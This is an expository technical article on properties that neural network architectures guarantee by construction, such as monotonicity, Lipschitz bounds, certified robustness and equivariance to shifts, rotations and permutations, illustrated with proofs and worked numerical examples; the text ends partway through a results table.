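# Mathematical properties that neural network architectures guarantee by construction

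## What it means for an architecture to guarantee a property

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training chooses the weights, so engineers mostly find out what a network does by running it. But a few properties hold whatever the weights are, because they follow from how the network is wired. The main ones are symmetry under shifts, rotations and reorderings of the input; a bound on how fast the output can change; an output that never falls when a chosen input rises; and, in language models, an output at each position that does not depend on later tokens (the word-pieces such models read and write).

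### Layers, training and the function class

A plain network does its work in layers. Each layer takes the values from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write layer $i$ as

$$v_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i v_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

where $W_i$ is a grid of weights and $b_i$ a list of offsets, which count as weights here too. ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinear step of this kind, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map.

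Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error as one number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, it stops at one setting of the weights. Training does not directly limit the network's output for inputs unlike the examples.

The architecture is everything about a network that training doesn't change, including the number of layers, the connections between them, and the nonlinear functions. An architecture's function class is the set of functions it can produce as its weights take every possible value. For the toy network $y = wx + b$, the class is the set of all straight lines, so no amount of training will produce a parabola. Replacing $w$ with its square, to get $y = w^2x + b$, shrinks the class to the lines that never slope downward, so nobody has to check a trained copy of this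 network for a downward slope.

### The definition, and softmax as a small case

A guarantee by construction is a statement about the whole function class. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $P$ is the property, the claim is

$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x:\quad P(f_\theta, x).$$

Some properties compare the outputs on two inputs, and the claim then covers every pair of inputs. Because the claim holds for every $\theta$, an untrained network with random weights has the property just as a trained or retrained one does.

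The most familiar example is softmax, the usual final step of a network that picks one of $n$ classes. It turns scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into

$$g_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{x_i}}.$$

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every output is positive because the exponential of any real number is positive. The outputs sum to one because their numerators add up to the shared denominator. This proof does not depend on the weights or on how the earlier layers computed the scores.

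### Three other routes to a property

An engineer who wants a property has alternatives, and product descriptions often blur them together. The cheapest is a penalty term, an addition to the loss that grows when the network violates the property on the training data. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, tested this on risk scores computed from 24 successive exposures, such as the share of a credit limit in use each month. The score should never fall when any exposure rises. During training the penalty version drew pairs $x \le x'$ (every exposure in $x'$ at least as large as in $x$) and added to the loss the average of

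$$\max(0,\; f(x) - f(x') + \varepsilon),$$

which is zero once the larger input scores higher by at least the small margin $\varepsilon$. On synthetic data, with 128,724 ordered test pairs per model, unconstrained networks put the pair in the wrong order 38.5 to 40.4% of the time. Networks with the penalty still did so in 34.5 to 35.6% of cases. The networks that were monotone by construction had no violations at all.

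Those penalty figures depend on how the test pairs are made. In more than half of the pairs, one exposure rose while the others stayed fixed. On randomly drawn pairs, the penalized networks did better, with an error rate of 6 to 7% in one of the two data settings and 28 to 29% in the other. Tan also used a single penalty weight, and a heavier one would have reduced violations but also lowered accuracy somewhat. But no weight turns the penalty into a guarantee. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that engineers usually apply penalties at the training samples, so the penalties affect the network's behavior only on inputs that resemble those samples. *DiffSlack* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the penalty weight and on how well the optimization went.

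In verification, by contrast, the engineer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes its weights, and has a program search for a proof that this one network has the property. Katz and colleagues did this for 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Verification can establish facts like this, about specific regions of input, that would be awkward to build into an architecture.

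Verification can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods settle the question quickly, but $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, which makes about $10^{90}$ combinations, and *Reluplex* introduced a way to skip nearly all of them in practice. The problem is still hard in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the earlier proofs that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to a specified output. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They also showed that the problem remains hard with a single hidden layer and a single output number.

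A complete verifier, one that always returns either a proof or a counterexample, has to solve exactly this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their largest benchmark network had 138 million weights, but most were far smaller. The benchmark's vision transformers (image networks of the same general design as language models) had only two and three layers because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. A proof of this kind also covers only one setting of the weights, so the network has to be verified again after retraining.

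Randomized smoothing yields a certificate that holds with high probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the input. Suppose $f$ picks the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then the answer of $g$ stays the same for every change to the input of Euclidean length less than

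$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave correct answers with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so strictly it is a guarantee for every setting of the weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing amounts to a fixed bound on how fast a rescaled version of the class probabilities can change. In practice the guarantee holds only with "high probability" because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running $f$ on many noisy copies of the input, and the estimate can be wrong. The user chooses how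 small to make the chance of error, and a smaller chance requires more runs.

### How the proofs usually go

Softmax is an easy case because the property concerns the range of the output, so the last step is enough to guarantee it. Properties that compare two inputs normally need an argument about every layer. The standard argument shows that each layer has the property for every value of its weights, and that composing two maps with the property gives another map with the property. By induction, the whole stack of layers has it at any depth.

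A network has the rising-output property if each of its layers preserves order. If no entry of $W$ is negative, then $x \le x'$ implies $Wx + b \le Wx' + b$, and ReLU keeps that order because it never decreases. If $g$ and $f$ both preserve order, then $x \le x'$ gives $g(x) \le g(x')$, which gives $f(g(x)) \le f(g(x'))$, so stacking layers preserves order too. Bounds on the rate of change multiply when layers are stacked. If layer $k$ enlarges any difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L_k$, the whole network enlarges it by a factor of at most $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$.

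In Tan's study, the guarantee "for every $\theta$" also covers networks thinned by dropout, a common technique for estimating a model's uncertainty. Dropout switches off random weights while the network runs. Switching off a non-negative weight sets it to zero, which is still non-negative, so the same proof applies to each thinned network. Tan sampled 200 of these networks and found no violations.

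Real networks are rarely plain stacks of layers, so a property must also be checked wherever paths join. Many designs add a layer's input back to its output, computing $x + h(x)$. If $h$ preserves order, so does the sum. But even if $h$ never increases the distance between two inputs, the sum can double it, as it does when $h(x) = x$.

A constraint on the weights can also exclude networks that have the property. For example, a network with negative weights can still be monotone, because two layers that each reverse the order of their inputs preserve it when composed. Requiring every weight to be non-negative excludes that network along with the non-monotone ones. Whether this matters depends on which functions the remaining networks can represent.

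### Four ways to impose a property

Engineers have four main tools for making a layer, or a whole network, fit such a proof.

An architecture with *shared weights* uses the same weights in several places. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across an image, so it applies the same arithmetic to a pattern wherever the pattern appears. Most built-in symmetries come from weight sharing.

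In *reparameterization*, the network computes its weights from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose result always meets the constraint. The square in $y = w^2x + b$ is one such formula. Tan used softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\theta})$, which is positive for every real $\theta$. Training can adjust $\theta$ freely, without clipping or correcting the weights. The guarantee holds for every value of $\theta$, but it doesn't cover later edits made directly to the computed weights. Reparameterization is the usual way to guarantee monotone outputs and bounds on the rate of change.

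An architecture can guarantee that an output does not depend on an input by removing every path from that input to that output. The causal mask in language models does this to make each position depend only on itself and earlier positions.

*A wrapper.* The engineer leaves the inner network alone and adds a step that corrects its output. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a method that appends a correction layer with an explicit formula. For a single linear limit $a \cdot y \le b$ on the output $y$, the correction is

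$$y' = y - \frac{\max(0,\; a \cdot y - b)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a.$$

Suppose two outputs set the power of two heaters, and their total may not exceed 10. If the raw output is (7, 5), which exceeds the limit by 2, the layer returns (6, 4). If the raw output is within the limit, the layer returns it unchanged. Smoothing also works as a wrapper around a classifier.

Wrappers are attractive because they place few requirements on the network inside, but a correction added only after training can leave the result worse than necessary. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the correction layer trainable, together with the rest of the network.

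### What a restricted network can still represent

Every guarantee shrinks the function class, so a designer will want to know whether it has shrunk further than the property requires. The standard yardstick is universal approximation. In the definition used by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a function class $\mathcal{F}$ is a universal approximator on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs if, for every continuous function $g$ on $K$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

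$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in K.$$

Ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. A classic theorem by George Cybenko, presented in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), shows that one hidden layer is enough, given sufficiently many units and an S-shaped nonlinear function.

A network with a built-in property cannot approximate functions that lack it, so its universality should be judged within a restricted class. The architecture is universal in this sense if it can come as close as desired to every continuous function on $K$ that has the property. Otherwise, the construction imposes an unintended restriction beyond the property itself.

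This happens with the most obvious monotone network, which has non-negative weights and ReLU activations. As Sartor and colleagues explain, such a network computes only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downward. The function $\log(1+x)$ rises but bends downward everywhere. Suppose a convex function stays within $e$ of it on the interval from 0 to 9. At $x = 3$, the convex function can be at most $0.77 + e$, while the target is 1.39, so $e$ is at least 0.3, however large the network. An engineer who did not know this might blame the poor fit on the training data or on monotonicity itself.

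A universality theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, not how many units they require or whether training will find them. Some of these theorems are also narrower than their names suggest. For networks that never enlarge the difference between two inputs, Brau and colleagues report universality results only for a single output number, and to their knowledge the case of several outputs is open.

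### Questions to ask of a claimed guarantee

Guarantees differ in which inputs they cover. Tan's theorem covers every ordered pair of exposure histories. A smoothing certificate covers a ball around one input, and the next input needs a new certificate. Guarantees from wrappers often carry conditions. The explicit formula in HardNet requires that the limits can all hold at once for every input in the stated domain. If one limit demands an output below 3 and another demands an output above 5, no layer can satisfy both. For curved constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output in repeated small steps. Its proof shows that, under certain regularity conditions, the output satisfies the constraints to any chosen tolerance, which is a weaker guarantee than always satisfying them exactly.

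A property proved for real numbers can fail in a program, because floating-point numbers have limited precision and a smallest positive value. Softmax outputs, for example, are always positive in real arithmetic but can be zero in floating point. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits for common formats. In 16-bit half precision, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. For the scores 0 and −20, the second softmax output should be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but the program returns exactly zero, and a later step that takes its logarithm gets minus infinity. The usual safeguard, subtracting the largest score from every score, prevents overflow but makes no difference here because the largest score is already 0.

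Verified networks have the same problem. Ladner and colleagues had to write a competition rule for counterexamples that break a property only to within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, because the reference run that checks them also has rounding errors.

A guarantee applies to a specific quantity. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, but answers with an output of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten. Likewise, a certified radius establishes only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighborhood. Certifying correctness would first require a precise specification of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

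The mistake can be harder to notice when the guarantee covers a quantity close to the intended one. Tan notes that lenders commonly make a risk score monotone in summary features of a credit history, which does not necessarily make it monotone in the raw history. One such feature is the slope of credit use over time. Suppose the risk score never falls when this slope rises. If a borrower had used more credit in the first month, with everything else unchanged, the slope would be lower and the risk score could fall.

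## Making a network respect shifts, rotations and reorderings

Many tasks have symmetries. A cat in a photograph is still a cat after it moves ten pixels to the left, the energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on its orientation, and the total of a list of prices does not depend on their order. Sharing weights can build such symmetries into a network. The proofs take only a few lines, but most ordinary image networks violate at least one of their conditions.

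### Groups, equivariance and invariance

A group is a set of reversible transformations, closed under doing one after another. The shifts of an image form a group, and so do its four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Write $gh$ for "do $h$, then $g$", and $g^{-1}$ for the transformation that undoes $g$. An action of the group assigns to every $g$ an operation $T_g$ on the data, so that $T_{gh} = T_g T_h$. If an image $f$ has the value $f(x)$ at pixel $x$, the action is

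$$(T_g f)(x) = f(g^{-1}x).$$

The inverse appears because the value now at $x$ came from $g^{-1}x$. For a shift by $t$, the right-hand side is $f(x - t)$.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call a map $\Phi$ equivariant if

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\, \Phi(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and every } x,$$

where $T'$ is an action of the same group on the outputs. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing, so that $\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x)$. A network that traces the outline of the cat should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the cat. A network that outputs the word "cat" should be invariant.

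A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. If $\Psi$ is equivariant too, then $\Psi(\Phi(T_g x)) = \Psi(T'_g \Phi(x)) = T''_g \Psi(\Phi(x))$. An invariant network is therefore usually a stack of equivariant layers followed by one invariant step, such as an average over all positions.

### Why a convolution commutes with shifts

Four values can be arranged in a ring, with the last next to the first. A shift moves each value one place to the right, and the last value moves to the front. Suppose a layer subtracts from each value the one before it. It turns (1, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −2, 0). Shifting the input gives (0, 1, 2, 0), which the layer turns into (0, 1, 1, −2). This is the earlier output shifted by one place.

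The same happens with any weights. A convolution on a ring of $n$ values computes

$$y(i) = \sum_{j} w(j)\, x(i-j),$$

counting positions around the ring. If $x(i-t)$ replaces $x(i)$, the new output is $\sum_j w(j)\, x(i-t-j)$, which is $y(i-t)$. The argument never uses the values of $w$, so this is a guarantee by construction. Written as a matrix, the layer repeats the same numbers in every row, one place further along each time:

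$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Convolutions are the only linear maps on the ring that commute with shifts. Every input is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the pulse (1, 0, 0, 0). A linear map that commutes with shifts must therefore output the same weighted sum of shifted copies of its response to that pulse. This response determines the map, and the output is the convolution of the input with it.

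In *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017) extend this idea to any finite group that permutes a layer's inputs and outputs. The layer is equivariant exactly when the permutations carry every weight onto an equal weight. A function that always outputs 1 is equivariant under every permutation, so they look for weight patterns that have the chosen symmetry and no larger one.

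The other parts of a layer are easily made shift-equivariant. ReLU acts on each value separately, so shifting before or after it gives the same result. The bias must be the same at every position. The sum of two equivariant maps is also equivariant, so residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve the property.

### Quarter turns and the group convolution

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant under rotation. A filter (the small grid of weights that the layer slides across the image) might respond only to vertical edges. If the image is rotated a quarter turn, those edges become horizontal and the filter no longer responds to them. Cohen and Welling solve this by applying the filter in all four orientations and keeping track of which orientation produced each response.

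Their group, called p4, contains every combination of a shift and a quarter turn, so an element $g$ amounts to a position together with one of four orientations. The network begins with a *lifting* layer, which computes one number for each element of the group:

$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{y} f(y)\, \psi(g^{-1}y).$$

Here $f$ is the image, $\psi$ is the filter and $y$ runs over the pixels. In practice the program applies the filter in four orientations, using an ordinary convolution for each, and gets four maps. With an edge filter, the four maps mark edges whose bright side is on the right, top, left and bottom, respectively.

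A quarter turn of the image turns each map in this stack and also moves the maps one place around the cycle, so a response in the "bright on the right" map moves to the "bright at the top" map. *Learning to Convolve* (Diaconu and Worrall, 2019) calls the movement around the cycle a roll.

Later layers receive this stack as input, so their filters have four maps as well. They compute

$$[f \star \psi](g) = \sum_{h \in G} f(h)\, \psi(g^{-1}h),$$

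where $h$ runs over the whole group. To prove equivariance, transform the input by any element $u$, so that $f(u^{-1}h)$ replaces $f(h)$:

$$\sum_{h} f(u^{-1}h)\, \psi(g^{-1}h) = \sum_{h} f(h)\, \psi(g^{-1}uh) = \sum_{h} f(h)\, \psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big) = [f \star \psi](u^{-1}g).$$

The first step renames $h$ as $uh$, which is valid because $uh$ runs through every element of the group exactly once when $h$ does. The final expression is the old output transformed by $u$. The same proof works for the lifting layer with pixels in place of $h$, provided that a quarter turn maps the pixel grid onto itself.

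The last stage pools over the group. Taking the largest of the four orientation values at each position gives a single map that turns with the image. The largest value in that map stays the same when the image is shifted or rotated by quarter turns.

Pooling over orientations works better at the end of a network than after every layer, because once a layer discards orientation, later layers cannot check whether two features are correctly turned relative to each other. Cohen and Welling tested this on rotated handwritten digits, with 12,000 images for training and model selection and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network had an error rate of 5.03%, and the best earlier method had 3.98%. A group network that pooled over orientations after every layer had 3.21%, and one that pooled only at the end had 2.28%. The late-pooling network had half as many filters per layer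 as the ordinary one, so the two had roughly the same number of weights. These error rates are dated, but the advantage of late pooling still guides designs.

Full rotation invariance can also be the wrong property, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, therefore pool over only part of the group. With twelve rotations in steps of 30 degrees, for example, a layer could take the maximum over 0, 30 and 60 degrees, then over 90, 120 and 150, and so on, leaving four values. A half turn moves these values two places around the cycle, so later layers can still distinguish a 6 from a 9. The researchers also prove upper bounds on how far a pooled value can change under small transformations. The proofs treat an image as a function on the continuous plane, and the researchers rely on experiments to check how well the ideas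 carry over to pixels.

### Every equivariant linear layer is a convolution

The converse proved above for the ring holds much more widely. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, consider compact groups, which include all finite groups and the continuous rotations of the plane or of space. In their networks each layer is a linear map followed by a nonlinear function of each value separately, and the group can carry any position in a layer to any other. Such a network is equivariant if and only if every one of its linear maps is a generalized convolution, which for a finite group has the form

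$$(f * \chi)(u) = \sum_{v \in G} f(uv^{-1})\, \chi(v).$$

On the ring, $uv^{-1}$ is $i - j$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For continuous groups, an integral replaces the sum. The shifts of an unbounded plane do not form a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis covers them with small changes.

The "if" direction uses the same renaming trick as before. The "only if" direction is harder to prove, and it is useful for judging claims about new layers, because any equivariant linear layer of this kind must be a convolution, even if it isn't presented as one. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews the proof and its extension in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018). The extension covers features that have a direction, such as an arrow at every pixel that turns when the image turns. Neither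 theorem applies to nonlinear operations like attention, which can be equivariant without being convolutions.

### Rotations by any angle

Rotating an image by 45 degrees moves most pixels off the pixel grid. Diaconu and Worrall explain that designers can either use only quarter turns or interpolate the rotated filter. But the proof that a network respects rotations requires the sum of products between image and filter to stay the same when both rotate together, and the usual interpolation methods do not preserve that sum. Diaconu and Worrall instead trained a set of rotated filters from examples, which made their networks less sensitive to rotation but provided no guarantee.

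Steerable features avoid storing a separate map for every angle. Describe the plane around a point by distance $r$ and angle $\varphi$, and use filters of the form $R(r)\, e^{im\varphi}$, where $m$ is a whole number and training chooses the profile $R$. If the image turns by $\theta$ about that point, the filter's response changes from $z$ to

$$z' = e^{im\theta} z.$$

A single complex number thus gives the response at every angle. Applying a filter of order $m'$ to a feature of order $m$ yields one of order $m + m'$, and the network may add two features only if their orders are equal. The nonlinear step must also preserve the relationship between rotated responses, which ReLU fails to do. With $m = 1$, a half turn of the input changes the response from 1 to −1. ReLU keeps 1 but turns −1 into 0, so the two results no longer differ by a half turn. A nonlinear function that changes only the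 magnitude of $z$ avoids this problem.

Kondor and Trivedi explain that in three dimensions, blocks of $2\ell + 1$ numbers replace the single complex number, and a rotation multiplies each block by a known matrix. On images, the pixel grid still makes the result approximate. Molecules are easier because the coordinates of atoms are real numbers, so there is no grid.

### Reordering the items of a set

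For a list of $n$ items, the group consists of all $n!$ orderings. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, show how little freedom this leaves. A layer with weight matrix $\Theta$ is equivariant under reordering exactly when

$$\Theta = \lambda I + \gamma\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf{T}},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf{T}}$ is the matrix filled with ones. Some reordering carries any diagonal entry to any other, and any off-diagonal entry to any other, so only two different numbers can appear. Each output is $\lambda$ times the item itself plus $\gamma$ times the sum of all items. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the list (1, 2, 4) becomes (9, 11, 15), and the reordered list (4, 1, 2) becomes (15, 9, 11).

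For invariant outputs, they use the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

in which one network $\phi$ processes every item separately and another, $\rho$, processes the sum. If $\phi(x) = (1, x)$ and $\rho(a, b) = b/a$, the result is the average. Any function of this form is invariant, because addition ignores order (apart from rounding error). They also prove that every invariant function has this form if the items come from a countable set. For real-valued items they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size. The class is also large enough in the sense of universal approximation: *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) credits Zaheer and colleagues, among others, with the proof for invariant networks and later work with the equivariant case.

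Networks on graphs use the same idea. In each round, every vertex adds up the values of its neighbors and updates its own value from the total, so renumbering the vertices reorders the resulting values but doesn't otherwise change them.

Attention, the operation by which the positions in a transformer exchange information, has this symmetry as well. Let each row of $X$ represent one token. Multiplying $X$ by three weight matrices gives $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf{T}}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is a fixed size and the softmax acts on each row. Reordering the tokens multiplies $X$, and therefore $Q$, $K$ and $V$, by a permutation matrix $P$. Since $P^{\mathsf{T}}P = I$,

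$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^{\mathsf{T}}P^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PV = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)P^{\mathsf{T}}PV = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

If every token can attend to every other, an attention network with no information about token order computes the same features for "man" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Word order affects meaning, so designers usually break this symmetry by adding position codes, numbers that mark each token's place.

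### Wrapping an ordinary network

A wrapper can also supply the symmetry. For a finite group and any network $f$, the average

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(T_g^{-1}x)$$

is invariant, because transforming $x$ only changes the order of the terms. For an equivariant output, the wrapper applies $T'_g$ to each term before averaging. Cohen and Welling already listed this among the older methods. It takes four runs of the network for quarter turns, but a set of ten items has 3,628,800 orderings. Averaging over a random sample of them gives only approximate symmetry.

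Canonicalization runs the network only once, after a wrapper has brought the input into a standard pose. On the ring, the wrapper could turn the input until the largest value comes first. Both (1, 2, 0, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 1, 2, 0) then become (2, 0, 0, 1), so the network receives the same input either way. If the output should move with the input, the wrapper undoes the turn on the output.

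Ties cause trouble. The ring (2, 1, 2, 0) has two largest values and so two candidate poses, (2, 1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 1). A program that takes the first largest value in memory picks one pose for this ring and the other after a shift by two places, which breaks the invariance. Frame averaging solves this by running the network on all the candidates and averaging the results. In general it averages over a subset $\mathcal{F}(x)$ of the group, called a frame, that moves with the input:

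$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}(x)|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{F}(x)} f(T_g^{-1}x), \qquad \mathcal{F}(T_u x) = u\,\mathcal{F}(x).$$

If the input changes to $T_u x$, each $g$ in the frame becomes $ug$, and $T_{ug}^{-1}T_u x = T_g^{-1}x$, so the terms being averaged stay the same. Averaging over a frame that contains the whole group gives the full group average, and using a frame with one element gives canonicalization.

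These wrappers can make the output jump when the input changes only slightly. The rings (2, 1, 1.99, 0) and (1.99, 1, 2, 0) are nearly identical, but their standard poses are (2, 1, 1.99, 0) and (2, 0, 1.99, 1). An ordinary network may give quite different outputs for these two poses. Frame averaging with this rule doesn't remove the jump, because it averages over both poses only when the tie is exact. A wrapper can therefore guarantee the symmetry but break a bound on how fast the output changes.

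### How stride breaks shift equivariance

Image networks usually shrink their maps from layer to layer to save computation. The simplest way is a stride of two, which keeps every second value. In the ring example, the layer's output was (1, 1, −2, 0) before the shift and (0, 1, 1, −2) after it. Keeping every second value leaves (1, −2) before and (0, 1) after, and neither is a shifted copy of the other. Summing over positions does not remove the effect of the shift, since the sums are −1 and 1. Only a shift by two places also shifts the shortened output, giving (−2, 1), which is (1, −2) moved by one place.

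The strides of successive layers multiply. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a widely used image classifier, at 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts.

They measured the effect using six standard networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. In one test they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, so that no part of the photograph was lost. The predicted class changed for up to about 30% of the images. When they instead moved a crop of the original photograph by one pixel, the predicted class changed for about 5 to 14% of the images. All the networks had been trained on randomly placed crops, so data augmentation had not removed the problem.

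*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) tests where the VGG network stops respecting shifts, layer by layer, using images that wrap around at the edges. Before the first subsampling, shifting the input image gave the same result as shifting the layer's output. After it, the two matched only when the image was shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling doubled this number.

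The underlying problem is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films seem to turn backward. Samples capture a signal faithfully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a feature map meets this condition, the sum over its sampled positions does not change under shifts. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling, and Zhang built this into networks. Max pooling takes the largest value in each small window. With windows of two and a stride of two, it turns (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), but after a shift by one it returns (1, 1, 1, 1). Zhang computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then subsamples. The two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are closer to each other but still different.

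With the strongest blur, the share of image pairs with matching predictions rose from 88.1% to 98.1% on small images when training included no shifted copies. On ImageNet, the share rose by at most 2.1 percentage points for the network ResNet50, and accuracy also rose slightly.

Blurring improves shift invariance but does not guarantee it. In a later revision of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with small photographs on a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps. For example, blurring a single pulse with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on the pulse's position. Both sum to 8, as they should, but if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first becomes all zeros while the second keeps a 1. Whether this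 happens depends on the trained weights, so blurring cannot guarantee invariance for all of them.

Avoiding subsampling altogether gives the guarantee. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on small images, and it was exactly invariant in their test and about as accurate (80%) as the version with subsampling. This approach takes a lot of computation on large images.

### Edges and padding

Unlike a ring, an image has edges, and most networks fill in zeros where a filter overhangs them. With a zero placed before the first value, the difference layer turns the input (3, 3, 3, 3) into (3, 0, 0, 0). Shifting this input around a ring leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant layer's output would also have to stay unchanged when shifted, but (3, 0, 0, 0) does not. The 3 at the front marks the edge, and later layers can use it to compute positions.

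Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, call conventional convolutional networks only approximately equivariant under shifts. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), a study of networks that score how alike two images look, widens the padding around the blur to reduce the effect. Circular padding, which treats the image as if its opposite edges touched, makes the proof exact again, but only for cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. When a real camera moves, new content enters the picture, so the guarantee does not apply.

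Many classifiers flatten the last feature map into a list and apply a layer with separate weights for each position. This can break shift invariance even if every earlier layer is exactly shift-equivariant. Averaging the map over positions before the final layer avoids this.

### Alias-free networks

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) replaces the blur with a filter that removes exactly the frequencies the coarser grid cannot represent. Its proof of equivariance covers the pooling step, but the nonlinear functions remain a problem because they create new high frequencies. Alias-free designs therefore move each feature map to a finer grid, apply the nonlinear function there, filter out the high frequencies and return to the original grid.

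*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applies this approach to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide amounts to a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift should move the map of tokens by a sixteenth of a position. The proof that attention respects reorderings covers only moves by whole positions. Position codes and the usual normalization, which rescales each token separately, also break the symmetry.

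They leave out the position codes, normalize with one scale for the whole layer, and use attention of the form

$$Q\, f(K^{\mathsf{T}}V),$$

where $f$ can be any function of a matrix. Each entry of $K^{\mathsf{T}}V$ multiplies a column of $K$ by a column of $V$ and sums over positions. A shift moves both columns together, so the sum stays the same, even for fractions of a position if the signals contain no frequencies too high for the grid. The output then combines the columns of $Q$ with coefficients that do not depend on the shift, so it moves exactly as $Q$ does.

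They compared this design with adaptive polyphase sampling, which works like canonicalization. It keeps whichever set of positions has the larger overall magnitude, instead of always keeping the even positions. In the ring example, it keeps (1, −2) both before and after the shift. The table gives their ImageNet results under cyclic shifts for two sizes of the XCiT transformer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same prediction after whole-pixel shift (%) | Same prediction after half-pixel shift (%) |
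|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, unmodified | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
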